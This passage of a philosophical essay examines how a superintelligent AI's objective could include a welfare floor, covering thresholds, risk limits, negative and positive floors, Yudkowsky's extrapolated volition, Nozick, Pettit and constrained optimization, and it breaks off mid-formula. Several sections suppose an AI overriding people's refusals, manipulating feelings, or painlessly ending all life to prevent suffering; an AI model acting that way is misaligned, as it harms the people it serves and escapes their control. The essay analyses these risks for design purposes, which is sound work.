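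Knight gives an example of a risk that most people would accept. An airport could replace its shabbiest terminal, which would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and pleasanter surroundings. Building the new terminal would probably cause a handful of serious injuries, while overhauling the old one would cause none. Knight thinks the airport may build the new terminal, but an AI with a lexical floor would have to choose the overhaul. One might object that the builders accepted the danger when they took the job. Knight replies that sufficientarians can't make this objection, because they help people below the threshold even when those people are responsible for being there. Someone who defends a hybrid target that lets people waive the floor's protection could still make it.

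A designer might instead compare each person's *expected* welfare with the floor. Someone at 60 with a one-in-a-billion chance of 9 has an expected welfare of almost exactly 60, so the AI can ignore the risk. But someone with an even chance of 0 or 30 has an expected welfare of 15, which is also above the floor. Few people would call the floor a guarantee if a million people each faced that gamble independently, because the AI would see no shortfall beforehand and about half a million of them would end up at 0.

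### Several thresholds or a finite weight

Using several thresholds might make the drop in importance less abrupt, but if each has lexical priority over everything above it, the same problem occurs at each one. Suppose an AI has thresholds at 10, 20 and 40. Lifting one person from 19 to 20 then outranks lifting 1,000 people from 21 to 60. Huseby's view has this problem at his highest threshold, where priority is still absolute. Dumitru reports in *Rescuing sufficientarianism from itself* (2020) that critics of such multilevel views also object to their disregard for inequality above the top threshold.

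The thresholds could have finite weights instead. For example, a gain could count eight times below 10, four times from 10 to 20, twice from 20 to 40, and once above 40. Act X is then worth 8 and act Y is worth 96,000. This answers the objection, but as the designer adds more and smaller steps, the weights approach a smooth curve on which 10 is no longer special. The result is prioritarianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines as ranking outcomes by a sum of well-being after a strictly increasing and strictly concave transformation. Under such a transformation, each extra point counts for less than the one before. However well off people were, the AI would still rank them by how badly off they are, so no protected zone would remain.

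A single threshold with a finite weight preserves more of the original idea, and Knight thinks sufficientarians would do better to adopt it. He would balance the floor against total welfare, the condition of the worse off and people's responsibility for their situation. He warns that the weight can still be too large. In his two-person case, with a weight of 101, welfare levels of 100 and 100 are worth 20,200 and levels of 200 and 99 are worth 20,199, so the outcome he finds unacceptable still ranks higher by one point. Defenders of this view must justify the position of the threshold, the extra priority for the worse off, and how to trade one off against the other, whereas a prioritarian must justify only the priority.

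With a population of eight billion, no weight seems right. To stop the AI from letting one person fall from 10 to 9 so that everyone else can gain a point, *K* has to be about eight billion or more. But a weight that large makes tiny risks important again. With *K* at ten billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of a one-point shortfall counts for ten points, as much as lifting someone from 11 to 21. With *K* at 1,000, the same risk counts for a millionth of a point and the AI can reasonably ignore it, but the AI would also let someone fall a point below the floor to give 1,001 people one point each.

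The weighted rule doesn't protect freedom either. Like Benbaji's version of the sufficiency view, it would have the AI maximize welfare above the floor and so stop Denis's betting. If the designer replaces welfare above the floor with autonomy, the AI has a reason to leave him alone. But his autonomy is only one quantity in a sum, so the AI could still restrict him if this freed enough other people.

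### A tolerated level of risk

An AI could also ignore any risk of falling below the floor that is smaller than some limit, such as one in a million. This removes the billion-to-one case, but small risks add up across people and over time. If a policy exposes eight billion people to a risk of one in two million each, the AI will ignore every one of those risks, and about 4,000 people will fall below the floor. Someone who runs the same risk every day for fifty years has about a one in 110 chance of falling below it.

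The limit should therefore apply to each person's total lifetime risk, and the designer has to choose how strict to make it. A limit of one in a thousand would let up to eight million people in a population of eight billion fall below the floor. A limit of one in a million would let about 8,000 fall, but the AI would probably have to stop people from climbing mountains, and perhaps from driving.

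The limit is another sharp line, since the AI must protect someone whose risk is just over it but not someone whose risk is just under it. But this repair still leaves a protected zone, because the floor gives the AI no reason to interfere with anyone whose risk is within the limit. It also stops the work on the floor from expanding forever. The AI needs a further rule for people whose risk it can't bring within the limit. If their claims have lexical priority, the thousand people at 11 must again wait for as long as one such person exists.

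### Uncertainty about where the floor lies

None of the theorems determines how high the floor should be. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, find the literature remarkably vague about how to identify the threshold, and they propose choosing it by vote. They show that simple majority voting works when the number of voters is odd. If each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it, nobody gains by voting dishonestly. Such a vote would settle where the threshold lies, but small differences around it would be just as decisive as before.

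An AI that remained unsure where the floor lies might not have a sharp line at all. Suppose that a point gained at welfare *w* counts for *K* if the floor is above *w* and for 1 if it isn't. If the AI averages over the possible floors, the point counts for

*K* × P(floor above *w*) + 1 × (1 − P(floor above *w*)) = 1 + (*K* − 1) × P(floor above *w*).

If the floor is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12, that probability falls steadily from 1 at 8 to 0 at 12. With *K* at 1,000, the weights are:

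| Welfare *w* | Chance that the floor is above *w* | Weight of a gain at *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 9 | 75% | about 750 |
| 10 | 50% | about 500 |
| 11 | 25% | about 251 |
| 12 | 0% | 1 |

The weight on gains now declines gradually instead of dropping at a single point, and this reverses the verdict on the original example. Between 9 and 10, the person in act X is below the floor with an average probability of 62.5 per cent, so act X is worth 1 + 0.625 × (*K* − 1). Each of the thousand people in act Y starts at 11 and is below the floor with an average probability of 12.5 per cent over the first point gained, so act Y is worth 49,000 + 125 × (*K* − 1). Act Y is better however large *K* is. It is better even if expected shortfall has lexical priority, because it removes 125 points of expected shortfall and act X removes 0.625.

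But this works only because the thousand people were close to the floor. If act Y lifted them from 13 to 62, they would certainly have enough already, and act X would win once *K* exceeded about 78,400. Under lexical priority, act X would always win. The uncertainty has moved the cliff to 12, the highest level at which the floor could be. If the AI can't rule out any height for the floor, there is no such level, so the weight keeps falling slowly at every level of welfare and the view again becomes ordinary priority for the worse off.

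Averaging also extends the floor's priority to people who probably have enough. Someone at 11 has a three in four chance of being above the floor, yet a gain to her counts about 251 times as much as a gain to someone at 12. This is a good reason to offer her help, but not to force it on her. A designer could have the AI average over the possible floors when deciding what to offer, and use the lowest of them, 8, when deciding whether to override a refusal. Someone at 11 would then receive generous offers and could turn them all down.

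The line at 8 would still be sharp, since the AI could overrule a person at 7.9 and not a person at 8.1. A sharp line is easier to defend as a limit on the AI than in a ranking of outcomes, because people need to know in advance when the AI may overrule them.

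## Preventing extreme suffering or guaranteeing goods

The designer of a welfare floor must choose between a negative floor, which prevents extreme suffering, and a positive one, which guarantees goods such as housing. The negative floor sounds less demanding, so it is natural to assume that it interferes less with how people live.

### Popper's case and Smart's reply

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for putting suffering first. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he denied that suffering and happiness are symmetrical. Someone in pain has a claim on other people's help, but someone who is doing well has no similar claim to extra happiness. He also thought that one person's pleasure cannot make up for another's pain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued on political grounds that rulers who try to make people happy tend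 to impose their own idea of happiness and to excuse present misery as necessary for future joy. In his view, people also agree more easily about misery, which they know from experience.

In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper argued that governments should remove concrete miseries by direct means and leave happiness to private effort, which is close to a hybrid target. But the direct means he had in mind included a guaranteed minimum income and new hospitals, which are positive goods. A government can hardly prevent destitution without making sure that people have things, so preventing suffering often requires guaranteeing a minimum of goods.

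Ninian Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied to Popper with the example of a ruler who has a weapon that would kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have a duty to use it. Smart admitted that Popper had other principles, including one against tyranny. He answered that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and the weapon would leave no one to suffer that misery.

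Popper probably never held pure negative utilitarianism. In *Negative utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart thought his brother Ninian's reading of Popper was uncharitable. Knutsson (2019) defends the pure view by arguing that its rivals do no better. Traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, would approve of killing everyone if the killer replaced them with beings with slightly more total well-being. This is a fair objection to traditional utilitarianism, but it doesn't help an AI designer, who need not build either theory into the system.

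Smart's example does apply to some negative floors. Suppose an AI follows the shortfall rule and counts only extreme suffering as a shortfall. Dead people have no shortfall, while everyone alive has some chance of future agony. If the floor has lexical priority, the AI would rank a painless end to all life above every alternative. A ban on killing wouldn't prevent this, because the AI could get the same result more slowly by making sure that nobody had children. The designer would have to count unwanted death and unwanted childlessness as shortfalls, or restrict what the AI may do to people without their agreement. Either way, the target would no longer be only about suffering.

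### What makes suffering extreme

*Pragmatically reframing ethics* assesses suffering by its intensity, duration and number of instances. It defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that someone undergoes involuntarily and wants to be rid of. It calls suffering unbearable when it is so bad that the person would, at that moment, rather die. On this view, no number of people in much milder distress adds up to one person in agony, just as climbing many small hills never causes altitude sickness.

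In *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, Vinding (2020) describes a different test, under which suffering is unbearable when it is so intense that the sufferer can't consent to it. The two tests can give different results. For example, a woman in a difficult labour may no longer be able to consent to the pain but have no wish to die.

Vinding uses the consent test to answer an argument against giving extreme suffering lexical priority. The argument starts with burning at 500 degrees Celsius for a day. Each step lowers the temperature by 10 degrees and makes the duration ten times longer, ending at 50 degrees for 10<sup>45</sup> days. If each step is worse than the one before, then enough time at a merely uncomfortable temperature is worse than a day of burning. Vinding replies that a constant temperature does not produce a constant experience. Anyone kept at 50 degrees for long enough would eventually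 feel more than discomfort, and a pain of constant intensity can be bearable for an hour and unbearable by the next day.

The consent test therefore gives more reason to think that a negative floor marks a real change in someone's life than that a figure such as 10 on a welfare scale does. But Vinding accepts that there may be no sharp line between bearable and unbearable suffering, so the AI would still need a rule for the cases in between.

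### How much agreement there is about suffering

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that people with very different values share an interest in preventing *suffering risks*, outcomes with severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth. Classical utilitarians count such an outcome as a great loss. People who care about flourishing or satisfied preferences should want to avoid it too, since minds in torment have little of either. Prioritarians would put the victims first because they are the worst off. On a rights-based theory, the suffering could violate a right to good treatment, or a right to autonomy if the victims had no meaningful way to escape.

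The agreement ends when preventing suffering means giving up other goods. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that a classical utilitarian might accept astronomical suffering if even more happiness were impossible without it. They therefore recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of either vast suffering or human extinction without increasing the risk of the other, so that people who rank the two differently can work together.

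This argument is good support for designing an AI that never causes or permits such a catastrophe, but much weaker support for a welfare floor for each individual. People can agree that a trillion lives of torment would be terrible and still disagree about whether one person's agony outweighs everyone else's freedom, or whether the AI may relieve someone who doesn't want relief.

Sotala and Gloor also point out that a floor covering only human beings would leave other minds unprotected. An AI that cared only about humans might build worker programs or run detailed simulations that could suffer, without caring whether they did. The designer of a negative floor would have to decide which minds it protects, and nobody yet knows what a mind needs in order to suffer.

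### What a positive floor might contain

The philosopher Henry Shue argued that subsistence is a basic right because nobody can enjoy any other right without it. A starving person may have a legal right to speak freely, but whoever controls her food can silence her. The argument should appeal to people who care more about liberty than welfare, because it makes food and shelter conditions of being free. It justifies only a modest floor, though, since people can exercise their rights without living especially well.

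Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities goes much further. It consists of life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (the ability to form and reflect on a plan for one's life); affiliation with other people; concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

Len Doyal and Ian Gough start from only two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, meaning the ability to deliberate and make decisions. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) summarizes what Doyal and Gough think people require to meet these needs, including nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe surroundings at work and elsewhere, health care, education, physical and economic security, safe birth control and childbearing, security in childhood,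 and significant close relationships.

A superintelligence could presumably supply most of these goods in any quantity, but close relationships are harder because they depend on other people. An AI could introduce a lonely man to a hundred likely friends, but to guarantee that one of them became fond of him, it might have to manipulate that person's feelings.

Including autonomy in the floor gives people's choices only limited protection. Denis, the van driver who refuses treatment for his foot, can deliberate and decide well. If the AI healed him against his will, he would still have that ability, so on this definition his autonomy might be intact. A designer who wanted the AI to respect his decision would have to add that requirement separately.

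### Two people who refuse help

Suppose Ruth is dying of bone cancer and refuses morphine because it makes her drowsy and she wants to finish writing to her children. If a negative floor measures only the intensity of pain, the AI must give her morphine against her will. The definition in *Pragmatically reframing ethics* gives less weight to pain that someone undergoes voluntarily, so Ruth may be above the floor as long as she accepts her pain. The consent test gives the same answer at first. But later that night she may no longer be able to consent to the pain, and the AI must then decide whether her earlier refusal still counts.

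A positive floor that guarantees health care offers a simpler answer. The AI keeps the morphine beside her bed, and she can take it or refuse it, as many legal systems already allow competent adults to do.

Suppose Tomas gives his flat, his savings and his winter coat to strangers. A negative floor permits the gift. The AI has no reason to act until cold or hunger is likely to cause him extreme suffering, which may never happen if he moves in with friends.

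If a man gives away his home, a positive floor requires the AI to respond at once. It could block the gift, which would seriously interfere with his freedom. It could let the gift stand and replace what he lost, but he could give that away too, and the AI would in effect be supplying whomever he chose. Or it could keep a room and regular meals available to him that he can't sell or transfer. He would be free to sleep outdoors and could come back whenever he liked. Shue's argument supports this last option, because a man with no means of subsistence may be unable to act on a change of mind.

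A negative floor could therefore intrude much more on Ruth, and a positive floor much more on Tomas. A negative floor can also be ambitious overall. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* points out that ending suffering throughout the living world would take a global bioengineering project, the kind of grand plan Popper opposed. A floor against only extreme suffering would be less ambitious, but torture, abuse at home and unbearable grief can happen anywhere, so the AI would need to be ready to act almost everywhere.

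### Access and use

These cases differ mainly in whether the AI guarantees access to a good or use of it. Guaranteeing *access* means making sure that a person can have the good if she wants it, while guaranteeing *use* means making sure that she has it whether or not she wants it. Nussbaum's approach relies on this distinction, because a capability is something a person is able to do. Someone with plenty of food who chooses to fast still has the capability to be well nourished.

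Negative floors can differ in the same way. The AI can guarantee that relief from extreme suffering is always available, or that nobody suffers extremely. Ruth and Tomas would then fare as follows:

| What the AI guarantees | Ruth refuses morphine | Tomas gives everything away |
|---|---|---|
| Access to relief from extreme suffering | She can refuse it and can change her mind | The gift stands, and help is there if he is freezing or starving |
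| That nobody suffers extremely | The AI relieves her pain once it is extreme, even if she objects | The gift stands, but the AI feeds or shelters him by force if necessary |
| Access to housing and health care | She can refuse it and can change her mind | The gift stands, and a room stays open to him |
| That everyone is housed and treated | The AI treats her even if she objects | The AI blocks the gift or makes him live somewhere |

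Whether a welfare floor guarantees access or requires use matters more to freedom than whether it prevents extreme suffering or guarantees goods. Either kind of floor leaves people in control of their own lives if it only gives them access to what it provides, but can override their choices if it requires them to use it.

Negative floors tend to guarantee use rather than access because of how people usually phrase them. "Everyone has a home available" describes an option, while "nobody is in agony" describes a result. A designer could rephrase the negative floor as "everyone always has an effective way out of extreme suffering." Sotala and Gloor's rights-based objection, that victims might have no meaningful way to escape, fits this version well.

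The distinction doesn't apply to some goods. If the AI cleans the air in a city, everyone there breathes it. An infant or an unconscious man can't accept an offer, and perhaps Ruth can't either once the pain has overwhelmed her. She also doesn't have real access to morphine if she doesn't know about it or has to beg for it.

The strongest objection to guaranteeing only access is that it still lets people come to serious harm. Denis already has access to treatment, and he will probably lose his foot anyway. Someone who wants the floor to protect welfare could reasonably call this only a standing offer of help. The defender of access has to reply that the floor hasn't failed someone who knowingly turns down that offer, and many people won't accept that in Denis's case.

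### Which floor is easier to measure

Popper thought suffering gave public policy a clearer target than happiness. But his examples were poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease, which an observer can identify without knowing how anyone feels. Suffering itself is much harder to measure. Patients often rate their pain from 0 to 10, but one person's 8 may be another's 5, and infants and many people with dementia can't give a rating.

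People may also misjudge what they would find unbearable. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, reliance on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. They note that the patients made these judgements in advance, not from experience. A superintelligence might learn to recognize agony from brain activity, but it would have to check its method against what people told it and monitor them closely.

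A floor that guarantees goods is easier to measure than one that prevents extreme suffering, because an AI can count meals, homes and clinics. A minimum income is even easier to measure. But goods are only a rough guide to how someone's life is going. A man with cluster headaches, which cause attacks of excruciating pain, may have good food, housing and medical care and still want to die during an attack.

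Guaranteeing access to relief would avoid part of this difficulty. The AI could check that an effective drug was within the man's reach and that he knew how to use it, without scoring his pain. It would still have to rely on him to find out whether the drug worked.

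## Proposals for a superintelligence with a limited protective role

Several writers on superintelligence have imagined an AI that protects people in a few important ways and otherwise leaves them alone, though few use the term "welfare floor." They disagree about what the AI should protect and who should be able to change its rules.

### Acting where people's wishes agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, proposes a superintelligence that would work out what people would choose if they had more knowledge, could think more quickly and were closer to "the people we wished we were". It would act on those wishes where they strongly agreed and leave people's options open elsewhere. Yudkowsky explains *volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is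 to take box A, but his volition is to have box B.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an example. The AI would stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to. It would not intervene over pizza toppings, because people might go on disagreeing about them however much they knew. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need much less agreement to prevent a particular disaster than to steer everyone towards a particular future. Such an AI would behave much like one with a negative floor.

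But nobody would set this floor in advance, so if people's extrapolated wishes contained no concern for some group, the AI would not protect it. Yudkowsky worried that 80 per cent of people might turn out to be selfish even on reflection. They could then approve a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule would not harm the voters themselves. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because he thought that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. In his design, the rules change when people's extrapolated wishes change. He considered adding an outside check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI began.

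Denis has heard the argument for treating his foot and still refuses. Yudkowsky thinks other people should respect that refusal, because people extrapolate each other's wishes badly and are too fond of interfering. He doesn't extend this rule to a superintelligence, which might extrapolate well. If people's wiser selves agreed that someone like Denis should keep his foot, the AI could heal it against his present will.

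Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* gives reason to doubt that such extrapolation can go very far. He imagines that ants have made humans serve them, and that a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council concludes that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so the humans build spaceships for them. Conitzer suggests that the council's question may be meaningless. A floor against agony and starvation requires less of the AI, because people already understand both and nearly all want to avoid them.

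### Better rules instead of a guardian

Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* compares two ways for an AI to ensure that someone ends up with at least $1,000,000. In the first, the AI forecasts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her $250. In the second, it gives her $1,000,000 without conditions, and she earns $999,750 on top. In the first case, the AI would have given her the whole million if she had earned nothing, so her work makes no difference to how much she ends up with, even though the $250 gift looks like the smaller interference. With the unconditional gift, every dollar she earns adds to her total.

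If *F* is the floor and *y* is what a person would earn on her own, a top-up leaves her with whichever of *F* and *y* is larger, and an unconditional gift of *F* leaves her with *F* + *y*. Most people probably picture a floor as a top-up, which leaves everyone who would have earned less than *F* with the same amount, whatever choices they make. An unconditional gift doesn't guarantee the floor, because Denis could gamble away his million, and the AI would then have to let him fall below the floor or top him up. Any guarantee removes some of the consequences of people's choices, but a lower floor removes fewer.

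Yudkowsky himself suggests in the essay that a superintelligence could help by giving people a world with improved rules. The rules would be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use, as they use gravity, and the AI would not adjust them to suit individuals. Suppose, for example, that nobody's wounds ever became infected. Denis might well keep his foot, without anyone having made a decision about him in particular. The rules would be guaranteed, and people would do what they liked within them. Yudkowsky had already described a small set of background rules like this in his 2004 essay, but he left it out of the AI's starting design so that humanity could choose whether to live that way.

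A reader of *Free to Optimize* objected that the rules people want may be too complicated to work without an intelligence to apply them. This seems right for much of what a welfare floor might cover. For example, a rule against unbearable grief, unlike a rule about infection, would need something that could judge when grief had become unbearable.

### Free communities under a minimal guarantor

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended an even more limited guarantor, a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Voters could not remove the rights it protects. He argued that no single way of life would be best for everyone, so the nearest thing to utopia would be a framework in which people could found communities, persuade others to join them and leave when they liked. Because its members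 had chosen to live there, a community could tax them heavily or forbid them to gamble, which the state may not do.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagined something similar in a 2014 essay about an archipelago where each group settles an island and lives by its own rules. A central government keeps the islands from attacking one another and guarantees that anyone can leave. Children pose a problem for both schemes because they don't choose the community they grow up in.

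Neither framework includes a welfare floor, but the right to leave may require one. A woman with no money, no schooling and nowhere to go can't make much use of that right. A superintelligence acting as guarantor could give her transport, a home elsewhere and an honest account of life there. Henry Shue's argument for subsistence rights supports this kind of positive floor, because the floor makes her freedom usable. Communities could then set higher floors for their own members, and Denis might join one that treated its members' ulcers even if they refused treatment.

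*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by the AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman, proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a limited protective role. The name comes from critics of the minimal state, who called it a night watchman. Neyman expects the period around the arrival of superintelligence to be frightening. His night watchman would settle international conflicts and stop anyone from making premature claims to space, and people could decide on larger ambitions later. It would protect humanity as a whole, so Denis, who refuses treatment, would benefit only from living in a safer world. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar idea in 2022. Dalrymple has also conjectured that people could write down a set of conditions that would keep humanity safe if an AI respected all of them.

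### Decisions put off or given away

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also wants to put off the largest decisions. He calls his aim *viatopia*, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards the best futures, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks the risk of extinction in such a state would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he drew an analogy with the convention that drafted the US Constitution.

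The drafters of a constitution for a superintelligence would face Yudkowsky's problem. If they list rights, they may get some of them permanently wrong, and if they leave rights out, a later majority may not add them. MacAskill discusses making commitments explicitly temporary as one way to keep options open. A welfare floor could lapse on a set date unless people renew it, though this might not reassure those who depend on it.

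*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, by Vladimir Nesov, describes a protected life that nobody would have chosen as a goal. Nesov expects that AIs that cared even slightly about humanity might let it live very well on a tiny share of the universe's matter, because they would give up so little. People could run their own lives within that share, since a superintelligence can aim not to coerce anyone, but only the AIs could change the arrangement. Nesov considers this a great loss because humanity would lose nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach, and no individual could ever grow to match the strongest AIs.

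Readers of his essay doubted that slight concern would be enough. One of them pointed out that billionaires could easily spare a stranger a few dollars and mostly don't. The discussion also raised the possibility that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone alive die and recreate the species later from genetic data, when this was more convenient. A guarantee to humanity as a whole might therefore do little for the people now alive, so a floor has to protect each person separately.

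### Misery just above the floor

A hybrid target permits some misery above its floor, wherever the floor is. Suppose Ines has lived for twenty years with a dull pain in her back and a marriage she hates, and together they are not quite bad enough to put her below it. A government could say that it can't afford to help everyone, or that it knows nothing about her. A superintelligence might know exactly what was wrong and be able to fix it within hours. If it does nothing, it resembles a lifeguard who watches a tired swimmer struggle for an hour because his orders are to act only when someone goes under.

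MacAskill argues that avoiding disaster would leave most of the possible good unachieved. He supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and that the future would then be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing the risk entirely would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90 per cent). He thinks a society like today's, but without its worst flaws, might be very far from the best.

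MacAskill's percentages are illustrative and concern humanity's whole future, so they don't measure what a welfare floor would achieve. But anyone who found them plausible would think that an AI devoted to the floor was neglecting most of what it could do. Allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering count for four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness, but lexical priority would require an unlimited weight.

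A defender of the hybrid target can reply that the floor marks where the AI may act without permission and doesn't limit what it may offer. The AI could offer to cure Ines's back and find her somewhere else to live. Most of the remaining misery would then be among people who had turned down help they understood. The rest would come from other people's free choices. If Ines leaves, her husband may be wretched, and the AI can't make her stay to spare him that.

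Someone who cares only about welfare will still hold the AI responsible if Ines refuses out of pride or habit, as they would in the case of Denis's foot. But her refusal is easier to respect than his, because she can change her mind next year and will have lost only a year.

### Living under a guardian

Defenders of autonomy object to the guardian even if it never intervenes. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, that is, without having to consider her interests and opinions. He calls this *domination*. A kind master who never interferes with his slave still dominates him, because the master could start interfering at any time. Sparrow's objection to superintelligence comes from the same tradition.

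*The Solved World*, a Substack essay, applies this thought to any freedom that an AI deliberately preserves, calling the choices it lets people keep "enclosures", however large and comfortable. *against agents as an approach to aligned transformative ai*, a forum post, argues that creating superintelligent agents, even aligned ones, would very probably amount to "a kind of existential catastrophe", because a flourishing future requires greater autonomy for individuals and groups.

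*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* offers the reply that people don't lose their agency merely because something else foresees their actions or carries them out, since the laws of physics carry out every human action and people still make decisions. This is a good answer to someone who thinks Denis's bets are less his own if an AI can predict them. It doesn't answer Pettit, because a superintelligence, unlike physics, can decide to step in.

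Pettit's account allows a better reply, since he doesn't count all interference as domination. In one of his examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If the man asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend is interfering, but on terms that the man set and can cancel. An AI that enforced a floor might likewise avoid dominating people if they chose the floor, knew its terms in advance, could change those terms and could challenge how the AI applied them.

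The comparison is weakest on control. The drinker decides what happens to his own key, but a majority, at best, would control a floor for billions of people. Anyone who voted against the floor would still have to live under it, as outvoted people do in any democracy. A majority that could lower the floor could also remove it for people it disliked. The designers could instead make the floor impossible for anyone to change. An AI that couldn't change its goal would be more reliable than a kind master, who might stop being kind, but the designers' mistakes would be permanent.

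Conitzer illustrates this kind of mistake with another story about the ants. The humans treat the ant hill as sacred and spread across the galaxy to defend it, but they may not move it or alter its structure. Some ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, but the rule that protects them makes this impossible.

A protected life may also mean less to the person living it. *Free to Optimize* gives the example of parents who help their children so much, with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, that the children don't need to do much and never become strong. Bostrom considers an extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a world where technology can do everything better than people can, so they have few practical reasons to work or study. He thinks they could still have pleasure, absorbing activities and purposes that they set themselves, as players do in a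 game. Bostrom isn't proposing a welfare floor, and a superintelligence could make human effort unnecessary with or without one.

A low floor answers this worry fairly well. It removes ruin but leaves love, skill and reputation to depend on what people do, just as a climber on a rope still has to climb the mountain. This answer is weaker if the floor rises over time, and it won't satisfy people who value the real possibility of ruin.

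### Whether one reply weakens the other

If the AI is responsible for whether Ines is miserable, it has to know about her back and her marriage, judge when to raise them and choose its words. But to avoid dominating her, it should follow rules she can predict and otherwise leave her alone. These aims conflict because more attentive help makes her life depend more on the AI's judgement.

A designer could reduce this conflict by setting fixed public rules for when the AI may use force and leaving its offers to its own judgement. Medicine works roughly like this, since the law determines when doctors may treat someone without consent, and doctors use their own judgement about what to recommend. But Ines can refuse a doctor's recommendation. A superintelligence might know what to say to her, and when, to make her accept, and an offer she is certain to accept is hardly different from a decision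 made for her.

The AI would therefore need limits on persuasion as well as on force. For example, it might describe its help to Ines once a year in plain terms and then wait for her to ask. She would stay in charge of her life, but some people who would have welcomed a second conversation would remain miserable. So the reply to the autonomy side weakens the reply to the welfare side, by the amount of welcome help that the limits prevent. This loss seems smaller than the misery above the floor described in the original complaint, because a plain offer of a cure would reach most people who want one.

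### Targets that sound kind

Some targets that sound kind would lead to disaster even if an AI pursued them exactly as its designers intended. Arbital's account of extrapolated volition suggested settling disagreements with Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each view has limited influence and can use it on the questions it cares about most. This seemed to protect minorities, since a few people who cared strongly about animals, for instance, could stop a largely indifferent majority from harming animals.

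In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in the original version of the model. If the parties fail to agree, each has a random chance of becoming dictator, and they bargain with that possibility in mind. Suppose one person in a hundred really wants to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99 would each create heaven for all, then the lottery is worth

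0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary person. An empty future is worth 0, so ordinary people would do better to let the one spoiler have everything he wants short of hell. Yudkowsky concludes that such a group could "steal the entire future".

If a welfare floor prevented any dictator from making anyone's life worse than −1, the lottery would be worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the spoiler would have almost nothing to threaten people with. But the floor would have to be in place before the bargaining began. If the parties negotiated over how high it was and whom it covered, the spoiler could use the same threat to lower it.

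An AI could also cause harm by pursuing a welfare floor, for example by painlessly ending all life to prevent future agony. In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans who serve the ants get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ant colonies to hunt with spears. Some of the ants get eaten before the humans kill the anteaters. The ants had wanted protectors, but they could not have foreseen the farms or understood them afterwards. An AI that scored itself by the number of people it lifted back above the floor would similarly have a reason to let people fall below it.

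## How a floor can be written into an AI system's objective

Engineers already know how to make a system pursue one aim while keeping another above a minimum. Someone booking the cheapest flight that lands before noon solves the same kind of problem. She rules out every flight that lands too late and picks the cheapest of the rest, without favoring one that lands at nine over one that lands at eleven. An AI with a hybrid target could likewise rule out every policy that leaves someone below the floor, then choose the remaining policy that gives people the most autonomy.

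A *policy* here is a complete rule for what the AI does in every situation. Let *A*(π) stand for the autonomy people have under policy π, *W*ᵢ(π) for the welfare of person *i*, and *F* for the floor. The target is then to

maximize *A*(π) over all policies π, subject to *W*ᵢ(π) ≥ *F* for every person *i*.

Because the condition covers everyone, the AI only has to check the worst-off person. Suppose it can choose between three policies:

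| Policy | Autonomy | Welfare of the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 10 | 4 |
| Offer help that people may refuse | 9 | 7 |
| Manage people's lives | 3 | 9 |

With a floor of 3, all three policies meet it and the AI leaves people alone. With a floor of 6 it offers help, and with a floor of 8 it manages people's lives. Raising the floor from 5 to 7 doesn't change the AI's choice, but raising it slightly above 7 reduces people's autonomy by six points.

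The score of 7 for offering help is right only if people accept enough of it. If Denis refuses treatment for his foot and stays at 4, offering help no longer meets the floor of 6, and the only policy left is managing everyone's life. A cleverer AI would look for a policy that overruled only Denis, but the formula would still require it to overrule him.

### The price of keeping the floor

Engineers often turn the minimum into a price. Instead of ruling policies out, they score each one as

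*A*(π) + λ × (*W*(π) − *F*),

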